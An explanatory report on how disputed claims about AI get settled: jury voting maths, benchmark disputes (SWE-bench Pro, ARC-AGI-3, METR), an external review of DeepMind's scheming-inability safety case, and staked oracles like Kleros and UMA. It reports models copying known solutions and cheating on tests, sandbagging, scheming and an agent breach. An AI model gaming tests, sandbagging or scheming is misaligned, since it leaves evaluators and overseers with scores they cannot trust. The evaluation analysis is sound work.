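P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n judges are right. This result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. The table applies it to the 57.6% that Carro and colleagues measured in their main debate condition, and to the 44.4% they measured among people who had started with a false belief about the topic.

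| Judges on the panel | Correct majority if each is right 57.6% of the time | Correct majority if each is right 44.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 61% | 42% |
| 11 | 70% | 35% |
| 101 | 94% | 13% |

If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote of eleven independent judges would be right about 70% of the time. But an average of 57.6% can combine easy questions with hard ones. Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 35% of the time on the other half, where most people share the same misconception. A single judge is right 57.5% of the time overall. A panel of eleven is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 15% of the hard ones, which averages 57%, no better than a single judge.

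There were too few human panels to show how independent people's errors are. Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate in different experiments. A simple majority was right in 45 groups, and weighting votes by confidence raised that to 47, which is only weak evidence that weighting helps. The 62.5% for a simple majority is close to what three independent judges would achieve if each were right 58.6% of the time, but 72 groups are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 74%. Starting beliefs again made a large difference, with simple majorities right in 83.3% of the groups where most members began with the correct general belief and in 41.7% of the others.

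The AI panels show the problem more clearly. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In one experiment, panels of three with a well-informed majority were right 92.6% of the time after reading the debate. Since the average across all panels was 49.0%, those with a misinformed majority must have been right only about 5% of the time. Using seven copies instead of three made no significant difference (53.8% against 56.3% for a simple vote). The design partly guaranteed this, because half the panels had a misinformed majority whatever their size. Real panels could have the same problem if all their members use the same AI model.

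A large panel can also magnify a small influence of rhetoric that all its members share. Suppose the rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested lower each judge's chance of being right by 8.6 points, from 57.6% to 49.0%. The chance that a majority of eleven judges is right then falls by 23 points, from 70% to 47%. These figures are only an illustration, because the two experiments used different questions.

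Discussion doesn't reliably correct shared errors. People who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before discussing it in small groups and 62.2% afterward. Requiring panels of three identical AI judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In those panels, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Even when no consensus was required, a lone dissenter with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. A tribunal can limit the pressure to conform by collecting votes before its members talk.

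Discussion did help when seven judges came from a mix of AI models. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer (27.8%) than to abandon a right one (11.1%). These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the backgrounds raised accuracy.

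## How can a claim about what a model can do be challenged?

Anyone with access to a model can challenge a claim about what it can do by testing the model. But honest parties can test the same model and still disagree about whether the score is real, whether the test measures the ability the developer claims, and whether the test conditions were fair.

### Whether the score is real

SWE-bench Pro is a widely used programming benchmark. In each task, a model must change a real software project, and automated tests then check whether the new feature works and nothing else has broken. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

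The models may have become much better programmers, but some of them also looked up the answers. The tasks come from changes programmers have already made, so the finished code may be in the project's history or on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI agent that read the records of test runs and found that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had retrieved the known solution in 63% of the tasks it passed. The model's scores fell sharply when Jain's team sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

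If a model passes 80 out of 100 tasks but copies 63% of those solutions, it has solved only about 30 by itself. That number is a minimum, since the model might have solved some of the copied tasks if it had been unable to copy.

Jain's study comes from Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool and so has an interest in how models compare. But others noticed the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a blog post by Vaughan (2026), reports a 21.48-point difference between one model's ordinary score and its score with protections against cheating.

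A referee could settle much of a dispute like this. The challenger points to the command that fetched the solution, and the referee looks for it in the record of the run. If the record is missing, the referee can order a new run with the project's history removed.

### Whether the test measures the claimed ability

A model that copies nothing can still get a misleading score if the tasks are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit with three parts:

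1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them distinguish a truly incomplete instruction from one that a programmer could clear up by looking around. A researcher made the final decision.
3. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis.

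The researcher and agents counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% are broken. The audit found four main faults:

- tests that insist on one way of writing the code, although the instructions don't mention it;
- instructions that leave out something the tests require;
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes;
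- instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Tests that check too little raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The engineers counted weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about 25% in which another fault could make a good solution fail. A model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of all tasks, so it must have passed some of that 25%, perhaps by guessing the missing details or by having seen the answer.

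The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because the engineers and agents closely reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, not the other 445.

Outsiders had complained months earlier. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks. In one task, the software had to check whether a value was absent from a list. The number 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the correct answer is "true", but the test accepted only "false". The project's programmers had made this mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the faulty version. Once an expert had found this error, a judge who can't program could see it too.

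A reader of the post reported checking the whole benchmark and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The reader told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The maintainers could ignore the challenge because they had no deadline for responding and no stake to lose.

### Whether the conditions were fair

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules. On the day in September when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from two different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next,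 and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the other harness, and at a lower cost ($18,817 against $26,098).

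OpenAI had already challenged the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to the ones it uses in its own products, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

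ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. Both arguments have merit, because a buyer wants to know what the product can do with its normal settings, while someone comparing two companies' models needs the same conditions for both. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also uses one plain setup for every model.

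Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site did this when it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Legislators can ask whether two scores came from the same harness without understanding how a harness manages a model's memory.

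### How to count cheating

Even with the same tasks and harness, the scoring rule can greatly change the result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a human would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways.

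| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. It succeeds 30% of the time if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the five attempts where it cheated are left out, it succeeds 60% of the time, but that is based on only five tasks.

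Each rule for scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success treats cheating as equivalent to doing the task. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

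The choice of rule also affects how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under METR's usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore make Sol look either ordinary or exceptional.

### Why "cannot" is harder to prove than "can"

One genuine success proves that a model can do something at least once. Someone who doubts it can ask to see the record or a repeat. A claim that a model can't do something depends on how hard the testers tried. For example, no leading model on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but OpenAI, using its own settings, got GPT-5.6 Sol through all six levels.

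A test can also miss a capability because it makes too few attempts. Suppose a model gives useful help with a forbidden task in 0.3% of independent attempts. A tester who tries 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no success (0.997¹⁰⁰), while a criminal who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one. If 100 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate with the methods tried is below about 3%. A better prompt or an additional tool could produce a very different rate.

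A developer that wants to show its model is good at programming will try many settings and publish the best result, but one that wants to show a dangerous ability is absent has a reason to stop testing early. Tests can also miss an ability because the model refuses to answer or deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, discusses OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had not reached the company's "Critical" level of biological capability, and quotes OpenAI's warning that refusals can make scores understate what a model can do. The commentator admits to lacking the biological knowledge to assess the tests, and most people who must rely on OpenAI's conclusion lack it too.

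The result of a challenge can depend on which side bears the burden of proof, as with a claim that no secret training took place. Reviewers can ask whether the developer's evidence is strong enough for the decision at hand, instead of demanding full proof from either side.

### How reviewers build a counter-case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argues that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then presents tests as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

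Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out to challenge this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their method, slightly simplified, was:

1. Establish exactly what the developer claims. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory.
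2. Work out independently how the system could cause harm, so that the developer's own list doesn't limit the search.
3. Check every step of the argument and write down each "defeater", meaning a reason to doubt that step.
4. Look for counterexamples to the general assumptions.
5. Ask of each test result whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.
6. Develop the best objections into counter-cases, which have their own claims, arguments and evidence.

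One assumption was that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. The first example is strong, but the second falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

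In one of their three counter-cases, they argue that the tests don't justify the claim of inability. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and some of them overlapped. In real use, the model might also have tools or information that it lacked in the tests. In the other two, they challenge DeepMind's reliance on human supervision and its reliance on testing the model without examining how the company builds and manages it.

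The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the claim that Gemini would lack them in real use. The evidence is therefore too weak for a high-risk decision, but its weakness doesn't show that Gemini could carry out a secret plan. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case for a decision or only for research.

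A counter-case can help a lay judge by listing specific points for the developer to answer, but this review had no judge. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, and the process ended after one round. That round took about four months of work by people with technical training, which a parliamentary committee or small insurer would struggle to pay for.

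### Choosing between two models with one true answer

Some capability claims only compare models, such as "our model makes fewer mistakes than theirs". *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) adapts refereed delegation to such claims. A learner with few resources questions two provers, who may each be promoting a different model. At least one prover is honest, but the learner doesn't know which.

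Suppose two models predict whether a pair of proteins will bind, and only an expensive experiment can reveal the true answer. The models agree on 990,000 of a million pairs. Those pairs can't show which model is better, because both models are right or both are wrong. Only the remaining 10,000 can, but a random sample of 1,000 pairs from the full million would include only about ten of them. Canetti and his co-authors designed a procedure that lets the learner sample directly from the 10,000 with the provers' help, while preventing a dishonest prover from distorting the sample.

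Each prover then reports what it claims is the true label for every pair in the sample. If they disagree about a pair, the learner runs the experiment for that pair. The result shows which prover lied, and the learner accepts the other's answers from then on. The learner therefore runs at most one experiment, however large the sample.

Except with a small probability that the learner can set in advance, the chosen model satisfies

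error rate of the chosen model ≤ (1 + ε) × error rate of the better model.

If the better model is wrong 1% of the time and ε is 0.1, the chosen model is wrong at most 1.1% of the time. A smaller ε requires a larger sample, which grows roughly with 1/ε². When the size of an error matters, not just whether an answer is right, the guarantee is weaker, and the chosen model's error can be up to 3 + ε times the better model's.

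If nothing is known in advance about the models and the truth, the provers' work can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method with this guarantee can avoid such growth, if certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. Accepting a small fixed error, η, as well can greatly reduce the provers' work.

The learner must also know how often each kind of case occurs and be able to choose which case to check. If it lacks either, it needs at least about 1/η true labels, or 1,000 for a fixed error of 0.1%. The method finds only the better of two models, and both may be too unreliable to use.

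### Letting an answer stand until someone refutes it

Often nobody has a true label to consult, because the questions are too hard for people to answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose accepting an answer as long as no opponent can convincingly show that it is wrong. Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, works like this:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models may attack them, and a single successful attack is enough to remove the question.
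2. A second model answers the question. The author may accept the answer or point to a specific fault, such as a case in which a formula fails.
3. If the author attacks, the two models may debate the point for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes.
4. If the panel is not unanimous, a person rules on the disputed point without having to judge the whole answer.

The author wins if its attack succeeds or the other model can't answer. Otherwise the answering model wins. If an attack shows that the question was faulty, nobody wins.

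The author may also object that an answer is too obscure to check. This gives some protection against obfuscated arguments, since an answer can lose for leaving out steps a judge would need, even if nobody can find an error in it. But an argument that includes every step could still contain a mistake that no critic finds.

Marro and colleagues turn the wins and losses into ratings with the formula

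P(answer stands) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − a − d)),

where b is the ability of the answering model, a is the usual difficulty of the author's questions and d is how much harder this question is than usual. If b equals a + d, the chance is 50%. If b is greater by 1, it is 73%.

In a test of the method, eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 fields of mathematics and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. People spent about 90 hours on rulings. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with the models' rankings on three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). The ratings also predicted 92.2% of results on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 64.6% for a simple baseline.

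The ranking stayed almost the same when weaker models, including the much older GPT-3.5, replaced people as the final judges. This is encouraging for judges who know less than the parties, but laypeople weren't tested, since the human judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use AI tools. The eight models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and such different models are much easier to rank than two leading ones.

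An answer that nobody has refuted may still be wrong. The researchers used another model to look for contradictions between unrefuted answers to the same question, and it found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). If the checking model was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was only 0–0.4% between leading models, but this check can't detect a mistake that both models share. Refutation also suits mathematics unusually well, because a wrong proof usually contains an error that someone can point to, while poor policy advice may not.

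### Tests written by rivals

A benchmark's writers can favour one developer, and a developer can train its model on leaked questions. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose PeerBench, in which many contributors write secret tests and put up collateral that they can lose for misconduct. A contributor first commits to the test and its scoring program with a hash. Each registered model takes the test once, and at least three reviewers rate the test from −1 to 2. When the platform retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers and reviews, so anyone can check the test against the hash.

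Better tests count for more in a model's score. The weight of a test is

0.7 × its average rating + 0.3 × (the contributor's reputation / 100, up to a maximum of 2),

or zero if the result is negative. A test rated 2 from a newcomer with no reputation has a weight of 1.4. A test rated 0 still has a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, so a trusted contributor could influence the ranking with poor questions.

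Reviewers also put up collateral, which PeerBench can confiscate for "systematic deviation from consensus". This discourages careless ratings, but it also punishes a reviewer who repeatedly finds faults that the others miss. If PeerBench had run SWE-bench Pro, a reviewer who correctly called a third of the tasks broken might have lost collateral until the others agreed. PeerBench is a prototype, and its designers ask for further research on whether its incentives work.

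### What a staked claim must fix in advance

Suppose a developer stakes money on the claim that its model can solve at least 70% of a certain kind of programming task. Unless the terms are clear, the losing side can always blame the conditions. The developer and the organiser would have to agree on at least these points before anyone runs the test:

| What to fix | Example | Argument it prevents |
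|---|---|---|
| Task set | 500 tasks drawn at random from a secret pool, after engineers have checked the pool and the organiser has published its hash | "Those tasks were broken" |
| Harness | A named version of the software, with no internet access or project history | "You switched off the model's memory" |
| Budget | One attempt per task and at most $20 of computing | "It would have succeeded with more time" |
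| Scoring rule | The share of tasks that pass, with copied solutions counted as failures | "That wasn't cheating" |
| Who may rerun it | Three named evaluators, within 60 days | "They were not qualified" or "Nobody could check" |

The claim must also identify the model, for instance by a hash of its weights. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing scores from an internal version of Llama 4 that the public could not use.

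The developer must then stick to its figures, because a challenger can't dispute a claim that keeps changing. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several scores after announcing the model. According to TNW, Astra's published hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which may explain the changes.

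Because results vary by chance, the terms also need a margin of error. Suppose the model's true success rate is 72%, so the claim of at least 70% is true. On 500 randomly chosen tasks, it would still score below 70% about 15% of the time, and an honest developer would lose its stake. If the developer lost only when the score fell below 66%, it would lose about once in 1,000 tests. But a model with a true rate of 67% would then pass about 70% of the time, even though the claim is false. Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of mistake but make the test more expensive.

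A developer could also stake money on a claim that its model can't do something, but the terms would have to specify how hard challengers may try. The developer might let ten teams make 1,000 attempts each, with agreed tools, and pay any team that gets the model to do the task. If every team failed, an insurer would know that this much effort wasn't enough, but not that the model can't do the task. The insurer would also need to know who chose the teams, since a developer could protect its stake by admitting only weak ones. For a dangerous ability such as helping to make a weapon, the organiser would have to vet the teams and keep any successful method secret, so fewer people could check the result.

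## Can a vote of jurors with money at stake settle what happened?

Anyone with access to a model can retest it, but nobody can rerun a past event, such as OpenAI's agent getting into Medicare's statistics in June. Bisection doesn't help either, because an event has no list of steps for a referee to redo. Staked schemes for claims about events therefore keep the bond and the challenge window but end in a vote. The voters judge the claim and deposit money, which they can lose if the majority disagrees with them.

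### A random jury

Kleros is an online court that runs on Ethereum. By its own count it has ruled on more than a thousand cases since 2018 and has over 760 active jurors in 23 specialised courts. A case goes like this:

1. The two sides reduce their dispute to a question with two possible answers, such as "Did the website meet the contract?", and send it to one of the courts.
2. People who want to serve in that court stake a token called PNK. A program picks jurors at random, and a larger stake gives a better chance of a seat.
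3. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the side with more votes wins.
4. Jurors in the majority earn a fee and share what the minority loses. Each court has its own fee, minimum stake and penalty. Kleros suggests lower amounts for moderating posts than for finding bugs in a program.
5. If someone appeals, a new panel hears the case. Each panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one.

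If the first panel has three jurors, the appeal panels have 7, 15 and 31, so each new panel outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. According to a paper on Kleros's design hosted by Nethermind, a blockchain software company, appeals also give early jurors a reason to vote as they expect a later panel to vote.

Kleros's example of a juror is Chief, a software developer in Nairobi who stakes 2,000 PNK to hear disputes about websites. He knows the subject, but nobody has checked his expertise. The Kleros tutorial tells jurors to vet themselves, so a juror in a case about an AI agent might never have seen an agent's log.

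### A claim that stands unless someone objects

UMA is an "optimistic oracle", a service that uses optimistic verification to report real-world events to blockchain programs. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a betting site where each share pays $1 if its outcome is correct and nothing otherwise. The table combines the current rules of Polymarket and UMA.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | A claimant names the outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750 |
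| Challenge window | 2 hours |
| First challenge | The challenger deposits the same amount, and someone makes a new claim |
| Second challenge | The dispute goes to people who have staked UMA's token |
| Debate | 24–48 hours on the chat service Discord |
| Vote | 24 hours to commit to a secret vote, then 24 hours to reveal it |
| Decision | Voters with at least 65% of all staked tokens must agree |

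A disputed bet takes four to six days to settle. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system introduced in 2023, adds that a vote must include at least 5 million tokens. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round, and after four misses UMA can delete the question.

UMA says that 99.8% of questions never reach a vote. This shows that the system is quick and cheap, but not that 99.8% of the answers are right, because a false claim also counts as settled if nobody notices it within two hours. That may be enough time for a football score that thousands of gamblers are watching, but someone challenging a claim about an AI incident might need weeks to find a witness.

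### Paying people to agree

The voting program cannot determine the truth, so it can only compare votes with one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes how this leads Kleros jurors to consider how the other jurors will vote. In game theory, an answer that people pick because they expect others to pick it is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

Under the rules in *DVM 2.0*, a voter loses 0.1% of their stake for each missed vote and each wrong vote, meaning one that differs from the winning answer. The correct voters share that money. The table shows how many tokens you would gain or lose if you had staked 10,000 and a fifth of all the stake ended up on the losing side.

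| | Most others vote "yes" | Most others vote "no" |
|---|---|---|
| You vote "yes" | +2.5 | −10 |
| You vote "no" | −10 | +2.5 |

Nothing in the table depends on what actually happened. If you are certain that the answer is "no" but think there is a 60% chance that most people will vote "yes", you lose 2.5 tokens on average by voting "yes" and 5 by voting "no".

A vote of jurors with money at stake works well when the truth is plain to everyone, because each juror expects the others to see it and voting for it is the safest choice. When the evidence is hard to read or the question is vague, jurors look for something else that others are likely to agree on, such as an earlier ruling, newspaper headlines or the known opinion of a large voter.

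### A bribe that may cost nothing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to exploit this. Suppose the true answer is "no" and somebody with a large bet on "yes" publicly promises to pay anyone who votes "yes" and loses 20 tokens for every 10,000 they staked.

| | Most others vote "yes" | Most others vote "no" |
|---|---|---|
| You vote "yes" | +2.5 | −10 + 20 = +10 |
| You vote "no" | −10 | +2.5 |

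Voting "yes" now pays better whatever the other jurors do. If every juror therefore votes "yes", that side wins, and the briber pays nothing because no "yes" voter has lost.

The briber must convince voters that the money is there, for instance by locking it in a program that pays automatically. The amount can be small because UMA's penalties are small. A losing side can hold at most 35% of the stake, so if voters had staked 20 million tokens, the briber would have to pay at most 0.2% of 7 million, or 14,000 tokens. Secret voting doesn't prevent the bribe, because voters reveal their votes afterwards and can then claim the money.

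Appeals make bribery harder in Kleros because the briber has to win over a larger panel each time. UMA relies on the price of its token to deter corrupt votes. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, and UMA argues that the token would lose much of its value in that week if 65% of the stake had voted for a false answer. Someone with $5 million in tokens would lose $1 million if the price fell by 20%. That would deter them from rigging a vote to gain $500,000, but not to gain $3 million. The price would fall only if people concluded that the vote was corrupt, which is less likely when the question was arguable. A briber who owns no tokens would also lose nothing from the fall. The voters who took the bribe would lose money, but a small voter can't prevent the fall by refusing.

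### A minerals deal and a suit

The first of two notorious Polymarket rulings came in March 2025, when UMA's voters ruled "yes" on whether Ukraine would sign a rare-earth minerals deal with the United States before April. The ruling settled $7 million in bets. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, there was no evidence of a deal, and one holder with more than 25% of the tokens "forced" the result.

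Gensyn is developing a rival system. "Forced" is also too strong if the 65% rule applied, because a holder with 25% of the stake would still need another 40 points from the remaining 75, or slightly more than half of the other voters' stake. But that is much easier to reach than 65%, and voters who knew how the largest holder would vote had a financial reason to vote the same way.

The second ruling was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. The first answer was "yes", after news outlets published pictures of him in formal clothes. Token holders then voted "no", arguing that an earlier ruling had found a similar outfit not to be a suit. The two answers came nine days apart, according to Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves*. Trading came to more than $240 million, but this counts every sale of a share and so overstates what people stood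 to lose.

The voters had to decide what "suit" meant, since nobody disputed what Zelensky had worn. The earlier ruling gave them something to agree on. Courts that follow precedent use earlier rulings in much the same way, but they have to give reasons, and their judges don't lose money for dissenting.

### Who votes

A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, matched UMA's voting records with Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest holders cast more than half of the votes. At least 60% of active voters were linked to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five.

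These figures show that many voters had a motive to vote dishonestly, but not that they changed any outcome. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost. Still, a 0.1% penalty does little to deter someone with a large bet on the answer.

One voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly bet on disputes he was voting on. He argued that voters who haven't bet spend "five minutes max" on the evidence, while those who have bet do the research. He has a point about effort, since the reward for voting correctly is tiny. But bettors' research helps others only if they then vote for what it shows.

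### What changed afterwards

In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed letting Polymarket set the bonds and challenge windows for its own questions and choose who may make a claim. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict claims to approved accounts that have made at least five claims in the past six months and been right at least 95% of the time. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong claims fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

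Those figures come from UMA itself and compare one month with the month before. Even if the approved list caused the whole fall, it would not have prevented either disputed ruling, because the voters made both. Anyone can still challenge a claim, and the token vote works as before.

Polymarket can also influence a result by publishing "additional context" that explains a question after betting has begun, and according to the Journal it has occasionally overruled UMA. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited the newest link between the two systems in July. It notes that an approved operator must record each result and that the program does not limit how long a question can stay open. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), Polymarket plans to move new bets on 2 November to a rebuilt system that can also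 take answers from sources other than UMA.

By May 2026, more than 1,150 bets had been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025, though betting had also grown a lot. Many of the disputes were about wording. In one, 87% of the votes were for counting a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government as a cease-fire with Hezbollah. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* on an argument over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

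A dispute about the company Strategy is closer to what would happen with AI incidents. The bet was on whether Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 between 26 and 31 May but disclosed this only on 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) explains that the answer could be "yes" because the sale took place in time, or "no" because nobody had confirmed it in time. Polymarket's clarification favoured "no", and during the vote a "yes" share cost less than one cent.

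AI incidents often come to light even later. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach twelve weeks after it happened. A bet on whether an AI agent would breach a government system "by 30 June" would have closed long before anyone outside the company knew the answer. The terms of such a bet would need to state which date counts and how long to wait for news.

### An AI model as the first judge

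Gensyn proposes that an AI model should give the first answer, instead of a person who posts a bond. The organiser would fix the model and its instructions before betting opened, so nobody's bets could influence either. Token holders could overturn the answer only with a very large majority.

Suppose the model is wrong with probability ε and overturning it takes a share α of the votes. An attacker needs α to overturn a correct answer, but only about 1 − α to protect a wrong one. Gensyn measures the weakness of the system as the larger of

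(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα,

which is smallest when α = 1 − ε. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the score is 4.75%. The score weights each kind of attack by how easy it is, so it is not the chance of a wrong verdict.

A 95% threshold would leave nearly every decision to the AI model. The 87% majority in the cease-fire dispute would have been too small to correct the model. UMA.rocks, a service that pools small holders' tokens, cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, which would have been enough to block any correction on its own.

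The 5% error rate is also only an example, and disputed questions are the hard ones. If the model were wrong on 40% of those, Gensyn's formula would put the threshold at 60%, which is lower than the 65% UMA now requires (Gensyn's comparison assumes 50%). Gensyn suggests adjusting the threshold to the model's stated confidence, which would help if that confidence were accurate on hard questions. Gensyn acknowledges that AI models make predictable mistakes, such as favoring whichever account sounds more confident. Someone who knew about these mistakes could bet on them in advance.

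There is little independent evidence. UMA developed its own AI system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, in 2025. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) combine programs, AI models and human experts in a staked vote, and report 72.4% accuracy. But they tested the system themselves, and it checks the reasoning of AI models rather than events in the world. The experiments on judge hacking are another reason for caution, since a model that rules on thousands of bets gives people many chances to learn which inputs sway its rulings.

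### Which facts about an AI incident a vote could settle

Staked votes are already used for questions about AI. UMA gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as an example of a complex question. Gensyn objects that no event will ever settle which model is better. The organiser can avoid this problem by naming a leaderboard, a harness and a time, so that voters only have to look up a number.

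Neither Kleros nor UMA has a well-known ruling on an AI incident, so their other cases are the only basis for judging how they would handle one. UMA limits its service to events with "public, credible evidence that voters can independently verify", which excludes much of what matters after an incident.

| Claim | Could a staked vote settle it? |
|---|---|
| The developer published a report on the incident by 30 September | Yes, if the terms say what counts as a report and where it must appear |
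| The service was down for at least an hour on 3 May | Yes, if the terms name measurements that the developer doesn't control |
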